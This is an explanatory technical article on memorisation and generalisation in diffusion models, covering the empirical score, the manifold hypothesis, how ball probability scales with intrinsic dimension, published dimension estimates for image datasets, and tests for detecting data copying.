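# Memorisation and generalisation in diffusion models: how much probability lies near the training points when data have low intrinsic dimension

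## Diffusion models, their training data and the manifold hypothesis

A diffusion model is a generative model, meaning a program that learns from a collection of examples and produces new, similar ones. Stable Diffusion, DALL·E 2 and many other image generators are diffusion models, and researchers use the same method for audio, video and protein structures. Training adds random noise to the examples and fits a neural network to remove it. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing a little noise each time until a clean image is left.

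If a network removed noise from its training images as well as any function could, it would generate only those images. Mirafzali and Marinescu (2026), in *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models*, call memorisation "the default" for this reason. Yet the networks people train in practice mostly produce new images.

### Noise, scores and sampling

Treat each example as a list of D numbers, that is, as a point in a space of D dimensions. D is the ambient dimension. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has D = 3,072, three values for each pixel. Write p for the true distribution of the examples, which nobody knows, and add noise of variance t:

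xₜ = x₀ + √t · z

Here x₀ is a draw from p, and z is a list of D independent standard normal numbers. Let pₜ be the density of xₜ. For small t it hugs the data, and for large t it is close to one wide Gaussian cloud. (Many papers also shrink the data as they add noise, the "variance-preserving" convention. That is a change of units, and results convert.)

The score at noise level t is the gradient of the log-density, ∇ log pₜ(x). At each point x it is an arrow in the direction in which log pₜ rises fastest, as long as the rise is steep. It has a useful second form. The density pₜ is an average of Gaussian bumps, one centred on each possible x₀, and the gradient of a bump at x is the bump's height there times (x₀ − x)/t. Averaging over x₀ and dividing by pₜ(x) gives

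∇ log pₜ(x) = (E[x₀ | xₜ = x] − x) / t

which statisticians know as Tweedie's formula. The expectation is the best guess, in the least-squares sense, at the clean example behind the noisy x. A good denoiser is therefore a score in other units.

This is what makes training possible. Nobody can compute the gradient of an unknown density, but anyone can add noise to an example and keep a record of the noise. Denoising score matching fits a network s(x, t) by minimising the average of

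‖ s(x₀ + √t · z, t) + z/√t ‖²

over examples, noise draws and noise levels. The target, −z/√t, equals (x₀ − xₜ)/t, an arrow from the corrupted point back towards the particular example behind it. Many examples could have led to the same xₜ, and the one output that minimises the squared error against all their arrows is the mean arrow, which is the score. Baptista, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization and Regularization in Generative Diffusion Models*, give the exact relation: the denoising loss and the mean squared distance to the true score differ by a constant that no choice of s can alter.

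A diffusion model generates a sample by reversing the noising process. It starts with x drawn from a Gaussian of large variance and lowers the noise level in small steps of size h. Each step moves x by h times the score and adds fresh noise of variance h. A deterministic variant moves x by h/2 times the score and adds no noise. With the exact score, the right starting distribution and vanishingly small steps, x has distribution pₜ at every noise level t and distribution p at the end in both versions.

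### The minimiser on n points

In practice p is out of reach, and training uses n examples x₁, …, xₙ in its place. Picking one of them at random and adding noise gives a mixture of n Gaussians, one centred on each training point, each with variance t in every direction. Call its density p̂ₜ. The argument above goes through unchanged with p̂ₜ in place of pₜ, so the function that minimises the training loss is the score of this mixture, the empirical score:

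∇ log p̂ₜ(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ(x, t) · (xᵢ − x)/t

wᵢ(x, t) = exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2t) / Σⱼ exp(−‖x − xⱼ‖²/2t)

Each training point pulls x towards itself, with each pull scaled by a weight, and the weights sum to one. Baptista and colleagues prove that this is the minimiser for any positive weighting of the noise levels in the loss, so reweighting the loss does not change the minimiser.

At large t the weights are nearly equal, and the score points approximately towards the average of the whole training set. As t falls, the nearest point quickly comes to dominate. Suppose the squared distance from x to its second-nearest training point exceeds the squared distance to the nearest by 1. The ratio of their weights is then exp(−1/(2t)), which is 0.61 at t = 1, 0.007 at t = 0.1 and about 2 × 10⁻²² at t = 0.01. Once the other weights are negligible, the score is almost exactly (xᵢ − x)/t, where xᵢ is the nearest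 point. The deterministic sampler then follows dx/dt = (x − xᵢ)/(2t), so x − xᵢ stays proportional to √t. The distance to the training point halves each time t falls by a factor of four, and reaches zero when t does.

*Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (2025) adds that the other points contribute only an exponentially small correction near xᵢ once √t is well below the smallest gap between training points. Baptista and colleagues prove the general result that a trajectory of the deterministic sampler can settle only at a training point or on a boundary equally far from two or more training points. They conjecture that a trajectory with a random start has probability zero of ending on a boundary, and their simulations are consistent with this. *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (2026) observes that noising and denoising have in effect become nearest-neighbour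 retrieval.

In statistics, p̂ₜ is called a kernel density estimate, which places a small bump on every data point and averages the bumps. The width of a bump, here √t, is the bandwidth. A sampler that follows the empirical score and stops at noise level t draws from this estimate, apart from a small error due to its Gaussian start. This amounts to picking a training point at random and adding noise to it. Li, Chen and Li (2024) prove this in *A Good Score Does not Lead to A Good Generative Model* and illustrate it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, where the generated pictures are training pictures with added noise.

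Li and colleagues also prove that, with enough training points, the empirical score is close to the true one and the sampler's output is close in total variation to a slightly noised version of the true distribution, which seems to contradict the first result. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one set. They conclude that a model can be close to the truth and still produce only replicas, but "replicas" seems too strong when both results hold. If the total variation is at most ε, the probability that a model's sample lands near a training point is at most ε higher than it would be for fresh data with the same noise. Each sample still comes from the bump around one training point, but the bumps overlap so much that nobody could tell which. In Li and colleagues' bound for data in a bounded region, the number of training points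 needed grows exponentially with D. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in 3,072 dimensions, far fewer than the bound requires, and models trained on it produce obvious copies.

### Two points on a line

Let D = 1 and let the training set be −1 and +1. The weighted average of the two points works out as tanh(x/t), so the empirical score is

(tanh(x/t) − x) / t

The score is zero where x = tanh(x/t). The curve y = tanh(x/t) has slope 1/t at the origin, so for t ≥ 1 it meets the line y = x only at x = 0. The density of the noised training set then has a single peak, midway between the training points, where there are no data. Below t = 1 this peak splits into two, with a dip between them. The peaks are at ±0.71 when t = 0.8, ±0.96 when t = 0.5 and ±0.999 when t = 0.25. This split is a pitchfork bifurcation, and *How Out-of-Equilibrium Phase Transitions can Seed Pattern Formation in Trained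 Diffusion Models* (2026) derives the same one for a two-component mixture in any number of dimensions.

For a sampler at x = 0.3, the score at t = 1 is −0.009, which is almost zero. At t = 0.25 the training point +1 carries 92% of the weight and the score is 2.1. At t = 0.05 the score is 14, and the sampler is very unlikely to receive enough noise to reach −1. If the two training points came from a uniform distribution between −2 and 2, the true score at 0.3 would be almost exactly zero at t = 0.05, because the true density is flat there. Two points are too few to show that the density is flat, and the minimiser of the loss gives a density with two sharp peaks instead.

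Raya and Ambrogioni (2023), in *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models*, analyse the same pair of points in the variance-preserving convention. They find that the centre loses its stability when the shrinking factor on the data reaches 0.644, which converts to t = √2. This is a little earlier in generation than t = 1, because their sampler also has to undo the shrinking and so pushes outwards. In their analysis, the random fluctuations around that moment decide which point the sample becomes; earlier ones lose their effect and later ones hardly matter. The value t = 1 for the peaks agrees with a general result in *From Modes to Memories* (López Amado, Fumero and Locatello, 2026), which studies repeated application of the exact denoiser at a fixed noise level. Every training point attracts its surroundings at low noise, and a single attractor remains once √t exceeds half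 the diameter of the data, which is 1 here. With many training points, the noise level at which a sampler commits to one of them is called the collapse noise level.

### The contrast with supervised learning

In supervised learning, where a network predicts labels from inputs, fitting the training data perfectly is often harmless. Networks large enough to fit random labels still predict well when trained on real ones, and the theory of benign overfitting describes when a model can fit every training example and still predict well on new inputs. Marion and Wu (2026) argue in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* that a diffusion model cannot both fit its training data perfectly and generalise.

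The difference lies in the loss. A supervised loss constrains a function only at the n training inputs, so infinitely many functions fit perfectly, and some of them are sensible. The denoising loss has only one optimal function, because Gaussian noise can move a training point anywhere in the space and the loss therefore constrains the function everywhere. At low noise this constraint is weak far from the training points, because inputs there almost never come up in training. Even the optimal function has nonzero loss, because the same xₜ can come from different training points and no single output is exactly right for all of them.

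Marion and Wu distinguish two properties that are often both called "generalisation". Novelty means that samples are not copies of training data, and fidelity means that they are good samples of the true distribution. Neither is enough alone, since pure noise is novel and a model that only copies its training data has high fidelity. Comparing training data with held-out data, the usual check in supervised learning, can miss copying. Marion and Wu trained networks on small subsets of CIFAR-10 and measured the distance from the generated images, as a collection, to the training images and to held-out images. The two distances stayed nearly equal throughout, even as the networks went from producing new images to producing copies. The denoising loss on held-out images did reveal the change.

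A diffusion model can therefore generalise only by missing the optimum of its training objective. *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (2026) lists suspected causes, including smoothness, architecture and short training. It also notes that a model that followed the empirical score would need a number of training points exponential in the dimension to avoid copying. That number is much smaller if the relevant dimension is the data's low intrinsic dimension rather than the dimension of the ambient space.

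### The manifold hypothesis

If a camera photographs a mug on a turntable under a dimmable lamp, each photograph might consist of 3,072 pixel values, but two numbers, the mug's angle and the lamp's brightness, determine all of them. As these two numbers vary, the photographs trace out a curved two-dimensional surface in a 3,072-dimensional space. According to the manifold hypothesis, real data also lie on or near a smooth surface, called a manifold, whose dimension k is much smaller than the dimension D of the surrounding space. The intrinsic dimension k is the number of independent ways an example can vary while staying on the manifold.

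*Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues, 2024) collects the evidence for the hypothesis. Pixel values drawn at random almost never form a natural photograph, yet any photograph can be deformed slightly and remain a photograph. Studies that estimate the intrinsic dimension k of standard image sets all find values orders of magnitude below the number of pixel values, D. The success of generative models also suggests that k is small, because the amount of data a kernel density estimate needs grows exponentially with k when the data lie on a manifold, and with D when they have no such structure. This argument becomes circular if one then uses the hypothesis to explain why the models work. The dimension estimates are better evidence, though they do not establish that the data lie on one smooth surface with one value of k. In looser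 versions of the hypothesis, the dimension varies from place to place, the surface has singular points, or the data merely concentrate near it.

Experiments cited in *An exact information theory* found that models which follow the empirical score still fail to generalise on data of realistic dimension, so a small k is not enough by itself. The manifold does change how to interpret a strong pull, because at low noise the true score is also steep near the surface. In the D − k directions that lead off the surface, the true score pulls back with a strength close to the distance from the surface divided by t, as Mirafzali and Marinescu explain, while along the surface it changes far more gently. Near a training point, the empirical score is steep in all D directions. A model that has learned how the mug can look and a model that has stored some photographs of it therefore have nearly the same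 score there, differing in only two of the 3,072 directions.

A generated sample's closeness to a training point is, by itself, little evidence that the model memorised that point. New photographs of a mug would also be close to old ones if there were enough old ones. *Generative AI in Turbulence* (2026) describes a stage of training at which generated samples are about as similar to their nearest training sample as distinct training samples are to one another. Generated samples may land near a training point because the true distribution puts a lot of probability there, because the model has stored the point, or because the model has spread probability along the manifold in a way that happens to include it. Another measurement is needed to tell these explanations apart.

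## How much probability a small ball holds

A new photograph can lie as close to a training point as a copy does, but new photographs come that close less often. Let B be the ball of radius r around a training point x. The ball mass is the probability that a sample falls in B, written p(B) for the true distribution and q(B) for the model. If the model copies x, then q(B) is well above p(B) for some small r. Checking this requires p(B), which can't be estimated by counting examples because a small ball usually contains no training point except x. It has to be calculated from a law for how ball mass shrinks with the radius.

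### A power of the radius

On a k-dimensional manifold, density means probability per unit of k-dimensional volume, which is length on a curve and area on a surface. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues stress that this is not a density in the usual sense. For a curve in the plane, probability is found by integrating the density along the curve. Integrating it over a region of the plane gives zero, however much of the curve the region contains, because the density is finite and the curve has no area.

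Let f be the density on the manifold. Seen from close up, a smooth manifold is almost flat and a continuous density is almost constant. The part of the manifold inside a small ball is then nearly a flat k-dimensional disc of radius r, and its probability is density times volume:

p(B) ≈ f(x) · ωₖ · rᵏ

Here ωₖ is the volume of the k-dimensional ball of radius 1. It equals 2 for k = 1, π for k = 2 and, in general, π^(k/2) / Γ(k/2 + 1), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The ambient dimension D does not appear.

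Halving the radius r divides the mass by 2ᵏ. The factor is 4 for the photographs of the mug, where k = 2, and 1,048,576 for k = 20. If images filled all 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10's pixel space, it would be about 10⁹²⁵. Reducing r by 10% removes 19% of the mass when k = 2 and 88% when k = 20.

### The exact form: k-regularity

Bhattacharjee, Dasgupta and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Data-Copying in Generative Models*, turn the law into a condition on ratios, so that f and ωₖ cancel. (They use it in a detector of copying, to extrapolate from large balls to small ones.) A distribution p is k-regular if, for every tolerance ε > 0, there is a threshold p_ε between 0 and 1 such that

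(1 + ε/3)⁻¹ · (r/s)ᵏ ≤ p(B(x, r)) / p(B(x, s)) ≤ (1 + ε/3) · (r/s)ᵏ

for every point x in the support of p and all radii s < r with p(B(x, r)) ≤ p_ε. B(x, r) is the ball of radius r around x, and the support is the smallest closed set that carries all the probability. One threshold has to work for every x.

The distribution p is k-regular if its support is a compact (closed and bounded) k-dimensional manifold and its density is continuous (their Proposition 4.2). The proof uses the fact that straight-line distance and distance along the surface agree in the limit of small distances. Curvature therefore doesn't affect the limit of p(B)/rᵏ as r goes to zero, which is f(x) · ωₖ. Compactness then ensures that the same threshold works at every point.

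The proposition is worded slightly too broadly. Its proof needs a density that is positive everywhere. With f(x) = |x| on the interval from −1 to 1, the ball of radius r around 0 has mass r², although k = 1. The proposition also allows the manifold to have an edge, where the condition fails. For the uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 and a point at distance δ from 0, the ball of radius δ has mass 2δ and the ball of radius 100δ has mass 101δ. The ratio is 50.5, but it should be about 100 under the law. This happens however small δ is, so no choice of threshold fixes the problem. At a smooth edge, the mass of a small ball is lower than in the interior by only a factor of two, but at a corner of a 20-dimensional cube it is less than a millionth of the interior value.

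A more practical worry is that the threshold p_ε may be too small. Training data can test the law only on balls that contain several training points, and such balls have mass several times 1/n. If p_ε is smaller than that, the law sets in only on balls too small to test with the data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that, for any detector of copying and any number of training points, there is a regular distribution whose threshold is so low that the detector is unreliable on it with that many points.

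### The expected count and the spacing

If a ball B is fixed before the training set is drawn, each of the n points lands in B with probability p(B), so the expected count in B is n · p(B). (For a ball centred on a training point, the other points contribute (n − 1) · p(B) to the expected count.) When p(B) is small, the count is nearly Poisson, and the ball is empty with probability approximately exp(−n · p(B)). *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ong, Bobrowski and colleagues, 2026) uses the limiting form of this approximation. If the density is bounded, and bounded away from zero, the neighbourhood of a training point increasingly resembles a uniform random scatter in flat k-dimensional space as n grows, with rate f(x).

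Setting the expected count to 1 and solving for r gives the spacing:

spacing = (n · f(x) · ωₖ)^(−1/k)

A ball of this radius contains no training points 37% of the time. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (2020) derives the distribution of the distance to the nearest training point from the fact that this point lies at distance r if the ball of radius r is empty and the thin shell just outside it is not. The mean of this distribution is the spacing times Γ(1 + 1/k), a factor between 0.88 and 1, so the spacing is close to the typical distance to the nearest training point.

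The spacing depends on the number of training points only through the factor n^(−1/k), so halving it takes 2ᵏ times as much data. Suppose 50,000 points, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, are uniform on a sphere of radius 1. On an ordinary two-dimensional sphere, the spacing is 0.009. On a 20-dimensional sphere it is 0.69, so the nearest training point is only about twice as close as one picked at random, which is about 1.4 away.

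### Many balls together

A model can copy any of its n training points, so the relevant quantity is the true probability of the union of all n balls, which is at most the sum of their probabilities. If the density is uniform and each ball's radius is c times the spacing, each ball holds probability cᵏ/n, so the union holds at most cᵏ. For c = 1/2, this bound is a quarter when k = 2 and less than a millionth when k = 20.

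Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn against ignoring the balls just because each one is tiny, since there are so many of them. With 50,000 training points, balls that each hold two millionths of the probability can together hold 10% of it.

The sum counts overlaps more than once, but the union's average probability over training sets can be calculated exactly. A new point falls in the union when at least one training point lies within r of it, which has probability 1 − (1 − p(B))ⁿ, or about 1 − exp(−cᵏ). For k = 2, this rises from 56% at 0.9 times the spacing to 70% at 1.1 times. For k = 20, it rises from 11% to 99.9% over the same range, so in high dimension almost every new point is about equally far from its nearest training point.

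Whether a close sample suggests memorisation therefore depends on k. Among new photographs of the mug, 22% would fall within half the spacing of some training photograph. With k = 20, only one in a million would, so a model that put even 1% of its samples there would be giving those balls ten thousand times their true probability. Uneven density has little effect on the radii when k is large. With k = 20, the local spacing is shorter by a factor of only 1.4 where f is a thousand times higher. But a ball of fixed radius holds a thousand times more probability there, so a detector with one radius for the whole dataset would raise false alarms in dense regions.

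### The ball that reaches the nearest training point

One can also let each ball grow until it touches the nearest other training point, instead of fixing its radius. *The limit distribution of the maximum probability nearest neighbor ball* (Györfi, Henze and Walk, 2018) uses a short argument about the mass of such a ball. If a ball around a training point x just reaches another random point X, its mass is the fraction of the distribution that lies closer to x than X does. This is X's percentile when points are ranked by distance from x, so it is uniform between 0 and 1. The ball that reaches the nearest of the other n − 1 training points therefore has a mass equal to the smallest of n − 1 independent uniform numbers, and the mean of that smallest number is exactly 1/n.

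With 50,000 training points, the ball that reaches the nearest neighbour has an average mass of 1/50,000, whether k is 2 or 3,072. This average doesn't depend on the density or the dimension, as long as exact ties in distance have probability zero. The dimension affects how large the ball must be to contain that mass.

The mass of a ball varies a good deal around its mean. It exceeds s with probability (1 − s)ⁿ⁻¹, so about 5% of training points have a ball with more than three times the average mass. Györfi and colleagues show that the largest of the n balls holds about (ln n)/n, which is eleven times the average for n = 50,000. The radii vary much less, since a tenfold difference in mass corresponds to a 3.2-fold difference in radius when k = 2 and a 12% difference when k = 20.

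Estimating k takes two such balls. If r₁ and r₂ are the distances from x to its nearest and second-nearest training points, the law implies that r₂/r₁ exceeds m with probability m^(−k). The density cancels out of this probability, and plotting it against m on logarithmic axes gives a straight line with slope −k. The two-nearest-neighbour estimator (TwoNN) uses this slope to estimate k, and many published estimates of intrinsic dimension come from TwoNN or related methods.

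### When the conditions fail

Curvature matters more in high dimension. On an ordinary sphere of radius 1, a ball of radius r around a surface point cuts out an area of πr², so the flat formula is exact. On the 20-dimensional sphere, the true mass is 41% below the formula at r = 0.5 and 64% below it at the spacing of 0.69. These errors are modest next to the factor of a million from halving the radius, but a ball can be too large for the formula to be accurate even when it is expected to contain only one training point.

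An unbounded density can change the exponent. For example, the density 1/(2√x) on the interval from 0 to 1 gives a ball of radius r around 0 a mass of √r, rather than one proportional to r. In the extreme case, a single image, such as a logo that appears on thousands of web pages, has positive probability. Any ball around that image has at least that much mass, however small its radius.

Noise raises the exponent at small radii. If a camera adds an independent normal error to each of D = 3,072 pixel values, with a standard deviation σ of one hundredth of the pixel range, the noise is too faint to notice, but two photographs of the mug in the same position now differ by about σ√(2D), or 0.78 of the pixel range. For balls with a radius r much larger than this, the exponent is still 2. As r shrinks below it, the exponent rises towards D, because the noise spreads the images in every direction.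 The noise that a diffusion model adds in training has the same effect.

Ong and colleagues tested this on 2,500 points from a six-dimensional sphere in an 11-dimensional space, where the spacing is about 0.37. Noise with σ = 0.01 separates coinciding points by about 0.05, and their dimension estimate rose only from 6.10 to 6.16. With σ = 0.1 the separation is 0.47, more than the spacing, and the estimate rose to 8.48. At that noise level, 11 of the 13 other methods they list gave values between 8 and 11. Ong and colleagues call the task "to some extent an ill-defined problem", since the noisy data do have dimension 11. It seems better to think of k as a property of the data at a given scale.

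Data can also lie on several manifolds of different dimension. A small enough ball around a point meets only the manifold that the point is on, so the probability in the ball scales as r raised to that manifold's dimension. Where two manifolds cross, the one with the lower dimension contributes most of the probability at small r. For example, if their dimensions are 2 and 20, r² is far larger than r²⁰. Osada (2026), in *Local Hessian Spectral Filtering for Robust Intrinsic Dimension Estimation*, built mixtures of manifolds of dimension 10, 80 and 200 in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Two neighbour-based estimators were wrong by 74 to 78 dimensions on average, whereas a constant estimate of 80 would be wrong by 63. On a single manifold of dimension 900, they gave estimates of about 75 and about 9.

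The ball-mass law suggests why, since masses between 1/n and 1 correspond to radii that differ by a factor of roughly n^(1/k). For 2,000 points and k = 900, the radii differ by less than 1%, so all the points are about equally far from each other and there is hardly any growth in radius to measure.

The choice of distance changes the constant in the power law but not the exponent k. If a new distance is always between a and b times the old one, the mass within a given radius is divided by a factor between aᵏ and bᵏ. With k = 20, doubling every distance divides the mass by about a million. A radius that identifies copies in pixel distance therefore can't be reused in the compressed representation that many image generators work in.

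### Published dimensions of image data

The newest estimates come from Huang, Chen and Chung (2026), in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*. They compare the distances and angles between neighbouring images with those in simulated data of known dimension, and report results for four variants of this method and for TwoNN. For MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 784 pixel values each, the variants gave 20 for the digit 3 and between 14 and 15 for the digit 7. For the birds and cats in CIFAR-10, their estimates ranged from 16 to 34. For ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they ranged from 21 to 45 for koalas and from 22 to 59 for butterflies. TwoNN's estimates were within these ranges for the photographs and below those of all four variants for the digits.

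The wide ranges suggest that the dimension estimates may be unreliable. When Huang and colleagues rescaled every koala photograph to the same brightness and contrast, one variant's estimate rose from 25 to 72, even though rescaling cannot add a way for koalas to vary. They found a similar effect in simulated data of dimension 70, where multiplying each point by a random factor lowered the estimate to 23 and dividing the factors out restored it to 72. Unequal contrast probably explains part of why the estimates for photographs are low.

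Other methods disagree even more about the simple digits:

- *Partially Linear Autoencoders for Manifold Learning and Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) cites a published range of 7 to 13 for MNIST, and autoencoders (networks that squeeze an image into a few numbers and rebuild it) that manage with 5 to 10.
- *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) cites 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, both read from a trained diffusion model, and regards the older figures as severe underestimates.
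- *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) ran eight estimators on the digit 1. Seven gave values between 8 and 15, and the eighth gave 85.

The survey also tested the estimators on 698 pictures of a sculpted face that vary only in two camera angles and the lighting, so the generally accepted intrinsic dimension is 3. Six of the eight estimators gave between 3.5 and 5.9, and the other two gave 10 and 26.

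Part of the disagreement may be real, because the methods work at different scales. An autoencoder can drop faint variation and still rebuild a digit well. Neighbour distances measure variation at the scale of the spacing between data points. Trained models can probe finer detail. *On Convolutions, Intrinsic Dimension, and Diffusion Models* (Leung, Hosseinzadeh and Loaiza-Ganem, 2025) studies an estimator for such models based on how the log-density changes with added noise. If finer detail adds directions of variation, the estimates should rise in that order, as they do here. But neighbour methods are known to underestimate high dimensions, which would produce the same order.

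*Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods* (2019) gives the most useful figures for the spacing because it measured it directly, recording the average distance from an image to its nearest neighbour in random subsets of different sizes. In MNIST, this distance fell with subset size n as it does for random points on a 15-dimensional sphere, and in CIFAR-10 as it does on a 35-dimensional one. The comparison with simulated spheres matters because the same simulations show that high-dimensional data approach the n^(−1/k) law only slowly.

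The table shows the consequences for several of these values. The number in its last column is also the factor by which a ball's mass shrinks when its radius is halved.

| k | Where the value comes from | Spacing after a tenfold increase in data | Increase in data that halves the spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The mug | 0.32 of the original | 4 |
| 15 | MNIST, *Asymptotic learning curves* | 0.86 | 33,000 |
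| 35 | CIFAR-10, *Asymptotic learning curves* | 0.94 | 3 × 10¹⁰ |
| 59 | ImageNet butterflies, highest value in Huang and colleagues | 0.96 | 6 × 10¹⁷ |
| 152 | The digit 9, from a trained diffusion model | 0.985 | 6 × 10⁴⁵ |

Even at the lower estimates of intrinsic dimension for photographs, more data hardly brings the training points closer together. *MGPO* (2026), a method for condensing image datasets, relies on this when it uses 200 images per ImageNet class instead of about 1,300. It takes k to be between 26 and 43 and reports that the larger set shrinks the gaps by a factor of 1.07 to 1.13, but its own formula, (1,300/200)^(1/k), gives only 1.04 to 1.07.

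With k = 35, a new image would land within half the spacing of a given training point 3 × 10¹⁰ times less often than within the full spacing. This estimate relies on the exponent measured at the full spacing also holding at half of it, which nobody has observed because checking by counting would take about 10¹⁵ images. Finer detail or noise would make the true probability smaller. Near-duplicates would make it far larger. If people often post the same photograph twice with different compression, new images land very close to old ones, and a model whose samples do the same is reproducing the true distribution.

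## Copying as excess probability near a training point

If a model of the mug photographs were perfect, with q = p, 22% of its samples would fall within half the spacing of some training photograph, the same share as for new photographs. Closeness alone doesn't show copying, so a definition of copying has to compare q(B) with p(B).

### A definition with two constants

Bhattacharjee and colleagues define copying with two constants, λ > 1 and γ between 0 and 1. A generated sample x′ is a (λ, γ)-copy of a training point x if there is a ball B centred at x such that

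- x′ lies in B,
- q(B) ≥ λ · p(B), and
- p(B) ≤ γ.

The constant λ sets how large the excess must be, and γ limits how much of the true distribution the ball can hold. Without γ, when λ = 20, a model could "copy" x in a ball that holds up to 5% of the true distribution. In CIFAR-10 that would be about 2,500 images, most of which have little to do with x. Because γ limits probability rather than distance, the ball can be wider where data are sparse. The copy rate of a model is the probability that one of its samples is a copy of at least one training point.

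A model that replays its training set picks one of the n points at random and returns it unchanged. Every ball around a training point has q(B) ≥ 1/n, however small its radius. If p has a density on the manifold, p(B) goes to zero with the radius. So for any λ and γ, a small enough ball around each training point meets the conditions, and the copy rate is 1. The perfect model has q(B) = p(B) for every ball, so its copy rate is 0.

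A kernel density estimate can fall anywhere between these two. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that for any n, bandwidth, λ and γ, there is a distribution on which the estimate has a copy rate of at least one half. Their proof spreads the data over a cube so wide that the bumps rarely overlap. The ball that contains half of a bump's probability then has a true probability of at most 1/(2nλ), while the model gives it at least 1/(2n). The proof picks the distribution after n. But on a fixed, well-behaved distribution, a kernel density estimate with a suitable bandwidth converges to p as n grows, and the copying fades. The estimate still stores every training point, but the definition concerns only the model's output.

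If λ is too small, the definition can mistake over-representation, where a model generates too much of one kind of data, for copying. *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models* (Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta, 2020) separates the two, using the example of an equal mixture of two Gaussians and a model that reproduces one perfectly and omits the other. This model has copied nothing, but q(B) is twice p(B) for balls around the training points of the Gaussian it reproduces. With λ = 2 and γ several times 1/n, nearly all its samples would count as copies. The same would happen for any λ up to 10 if a model generated only one of ten equally common classes. It seems safest to set λ well above any over-representation that a model's ordinary errors could produce.

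### How the excess depends on the radius

A simplified case shows at which radii to look for copying. Suppose the model keeps probability 1/n in a very narrow bump on each training point, and the density is constant near x. A ball B around x contains the whole of x's own bump, plus the bumps of any other training points that happen to fall in it. On average those others contribute about p(B), so

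q(B) ≈ 1/n + p(B)

q(B) / p(B) ≈ 1 + 1/(n · p(B)) = 1 + (spacing/r)ᵏ

The excess is 1 divided by the expected count. When the ball's radius equals the spacing, the expected count is 1, so the model gives the ball twice its true probability in any dimension. The excess shrinks towards zero as the radius increases and grows as it decreases, much faster in both cases when k is large.

| k | q(B)/p(B) at half the spacing | At the spacing | At twice the spacing | Largest radius with q(B) ≥ 20 · p(B) |
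|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 1.25 | 0.23 of the spacing |
| 20 | 1 million | 2 | 1.000001 | 0.86 of the spacing |
| 35 | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 2 | 1 + 3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.92 of the spacing |

When a model copies only a few training points, the excess probability near them can be detected in larger balls. If the model gives one point a hundred times the usual 1/n share of probability, the ratio is about 100 even in a ball around that point whose radius is the full spacing between training points.

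If each bump is flat, with radius h along the manifold, nothing changes for r above h. For r below h, the bump's contribution and the true probability both shrink as rᵏ, so the ratio stays at its value at r = h, which is 1 plus the reciprocal of the expected number of training points in a ball of that radius. If that ball contains 100 training points on average, the excess is at most 1%, and no detector with a sensible λ would flag it as copying.

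A Gaussian bump fades sooner as h grows, because in k dimensions most of its probability lies at a distance of about h√k from its centre. With k = 20, the ratio at the centre has fallen to 2 when h is a third of the spacing. If the noise is added in all D pixel directions, it also moves the copies off the manifold. With h equal to one hundredth of the pixel range and D = 3,072, a noisy copy lies about 0.55 from the original, so a ball of radius 0.3 around the original would miss almost all such copies. This is a good reason for the definition to allow any radius that keeps p(B) below γ.

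### Estimating the excess from data

The detector that Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose needs the training set, the intrinsic dimension k and as many samples from the model as it asks for. It works as follows:

1. It estimates q(B) by generating a very large number of samples and counting those that fall in B.
2. It estimates p(B) by counting training points if B contains at least b of them. For a smaller ball, it finds the radius R at which the ball around x contains b training points and scales down by the power law, which gives (b/n) · (r/R)ᵏ.
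3. For each training point, it finds the largest radius at which the estimates satisfy q(B) ≥ λ · p(B) and p(B) ≤ γ.
4. It generates new samples and reports the fraction that falls in at least one of these balls.

The second step relies on the value of k and on k-regularity, the condition that p(B) follows the power law in every ball with probability below a threshold p_ε. Suppose b = 400 and k = 20, and the detector scales down to a ball with an expected count of 1/19. The true probability falls by a factor of 7,600, while the radius falls by a factor of only 1.56. If the detector took k to be 15, it would reduce the probability by a factor of only 814 and so overestimate p(B) about ninefold. An excess of 20 would then look like an excess of about 2. Published estimates of k for the same images differ by more than these two values do.

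For a k-regular distribution, the detector succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ once the number of training points is of order

D · ln(D/(δ · ε · p_ε)) / (ε² · p_ε)

A detector succeeds if its reported rate is within ε of the true copy rate, after allowing λ and γ to shift by a factor of 1 + ε. The factor 1/p_ε is unavoidable, because the low-threshold distributions on which any given detector fails require on the order of 1/p_ε training points. This lower bound matches the upper bound in its dependence on p_ε, but not on D or ε.

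The upper bound is reassuring only in the limit of large training sets. With ε = δ = 1/3 and the most favourable possible threshold, p_ε = 1, the constants in the proof that the estimates of p(B) are accurate require about 455,000 training points for data in the plane and about 500 million for images the size of CIFAR-10's. Bhattacharjee and colleagues regard the bound as closer to a convergence result, and they use far less data in practice.

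### The half-moons test

The older test by Meehan and colleagues avoids estimating p(B) by using real data held out from training. It measures the distance from each generated point and each held-out point to the nearest training point, then compares these distances for every pair of one generated and one held-out point. If the generated point is farther away in about half of the pairs, there is no sign of copying. A much smaller fraction suggests copying, and the Mann–Whitney test, a standard rank test, gives the significance.

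A model can be too close to the training data in one region and too far from it in another, so that the two errors cancel in a test over the whole space. Meehan and colleagues therefore divide the space into regions and run the test in each. In one model of handwritten digits, they found a score of −8.5 standard deviations (copying) in one region and +3.3 (underfitting) in another.

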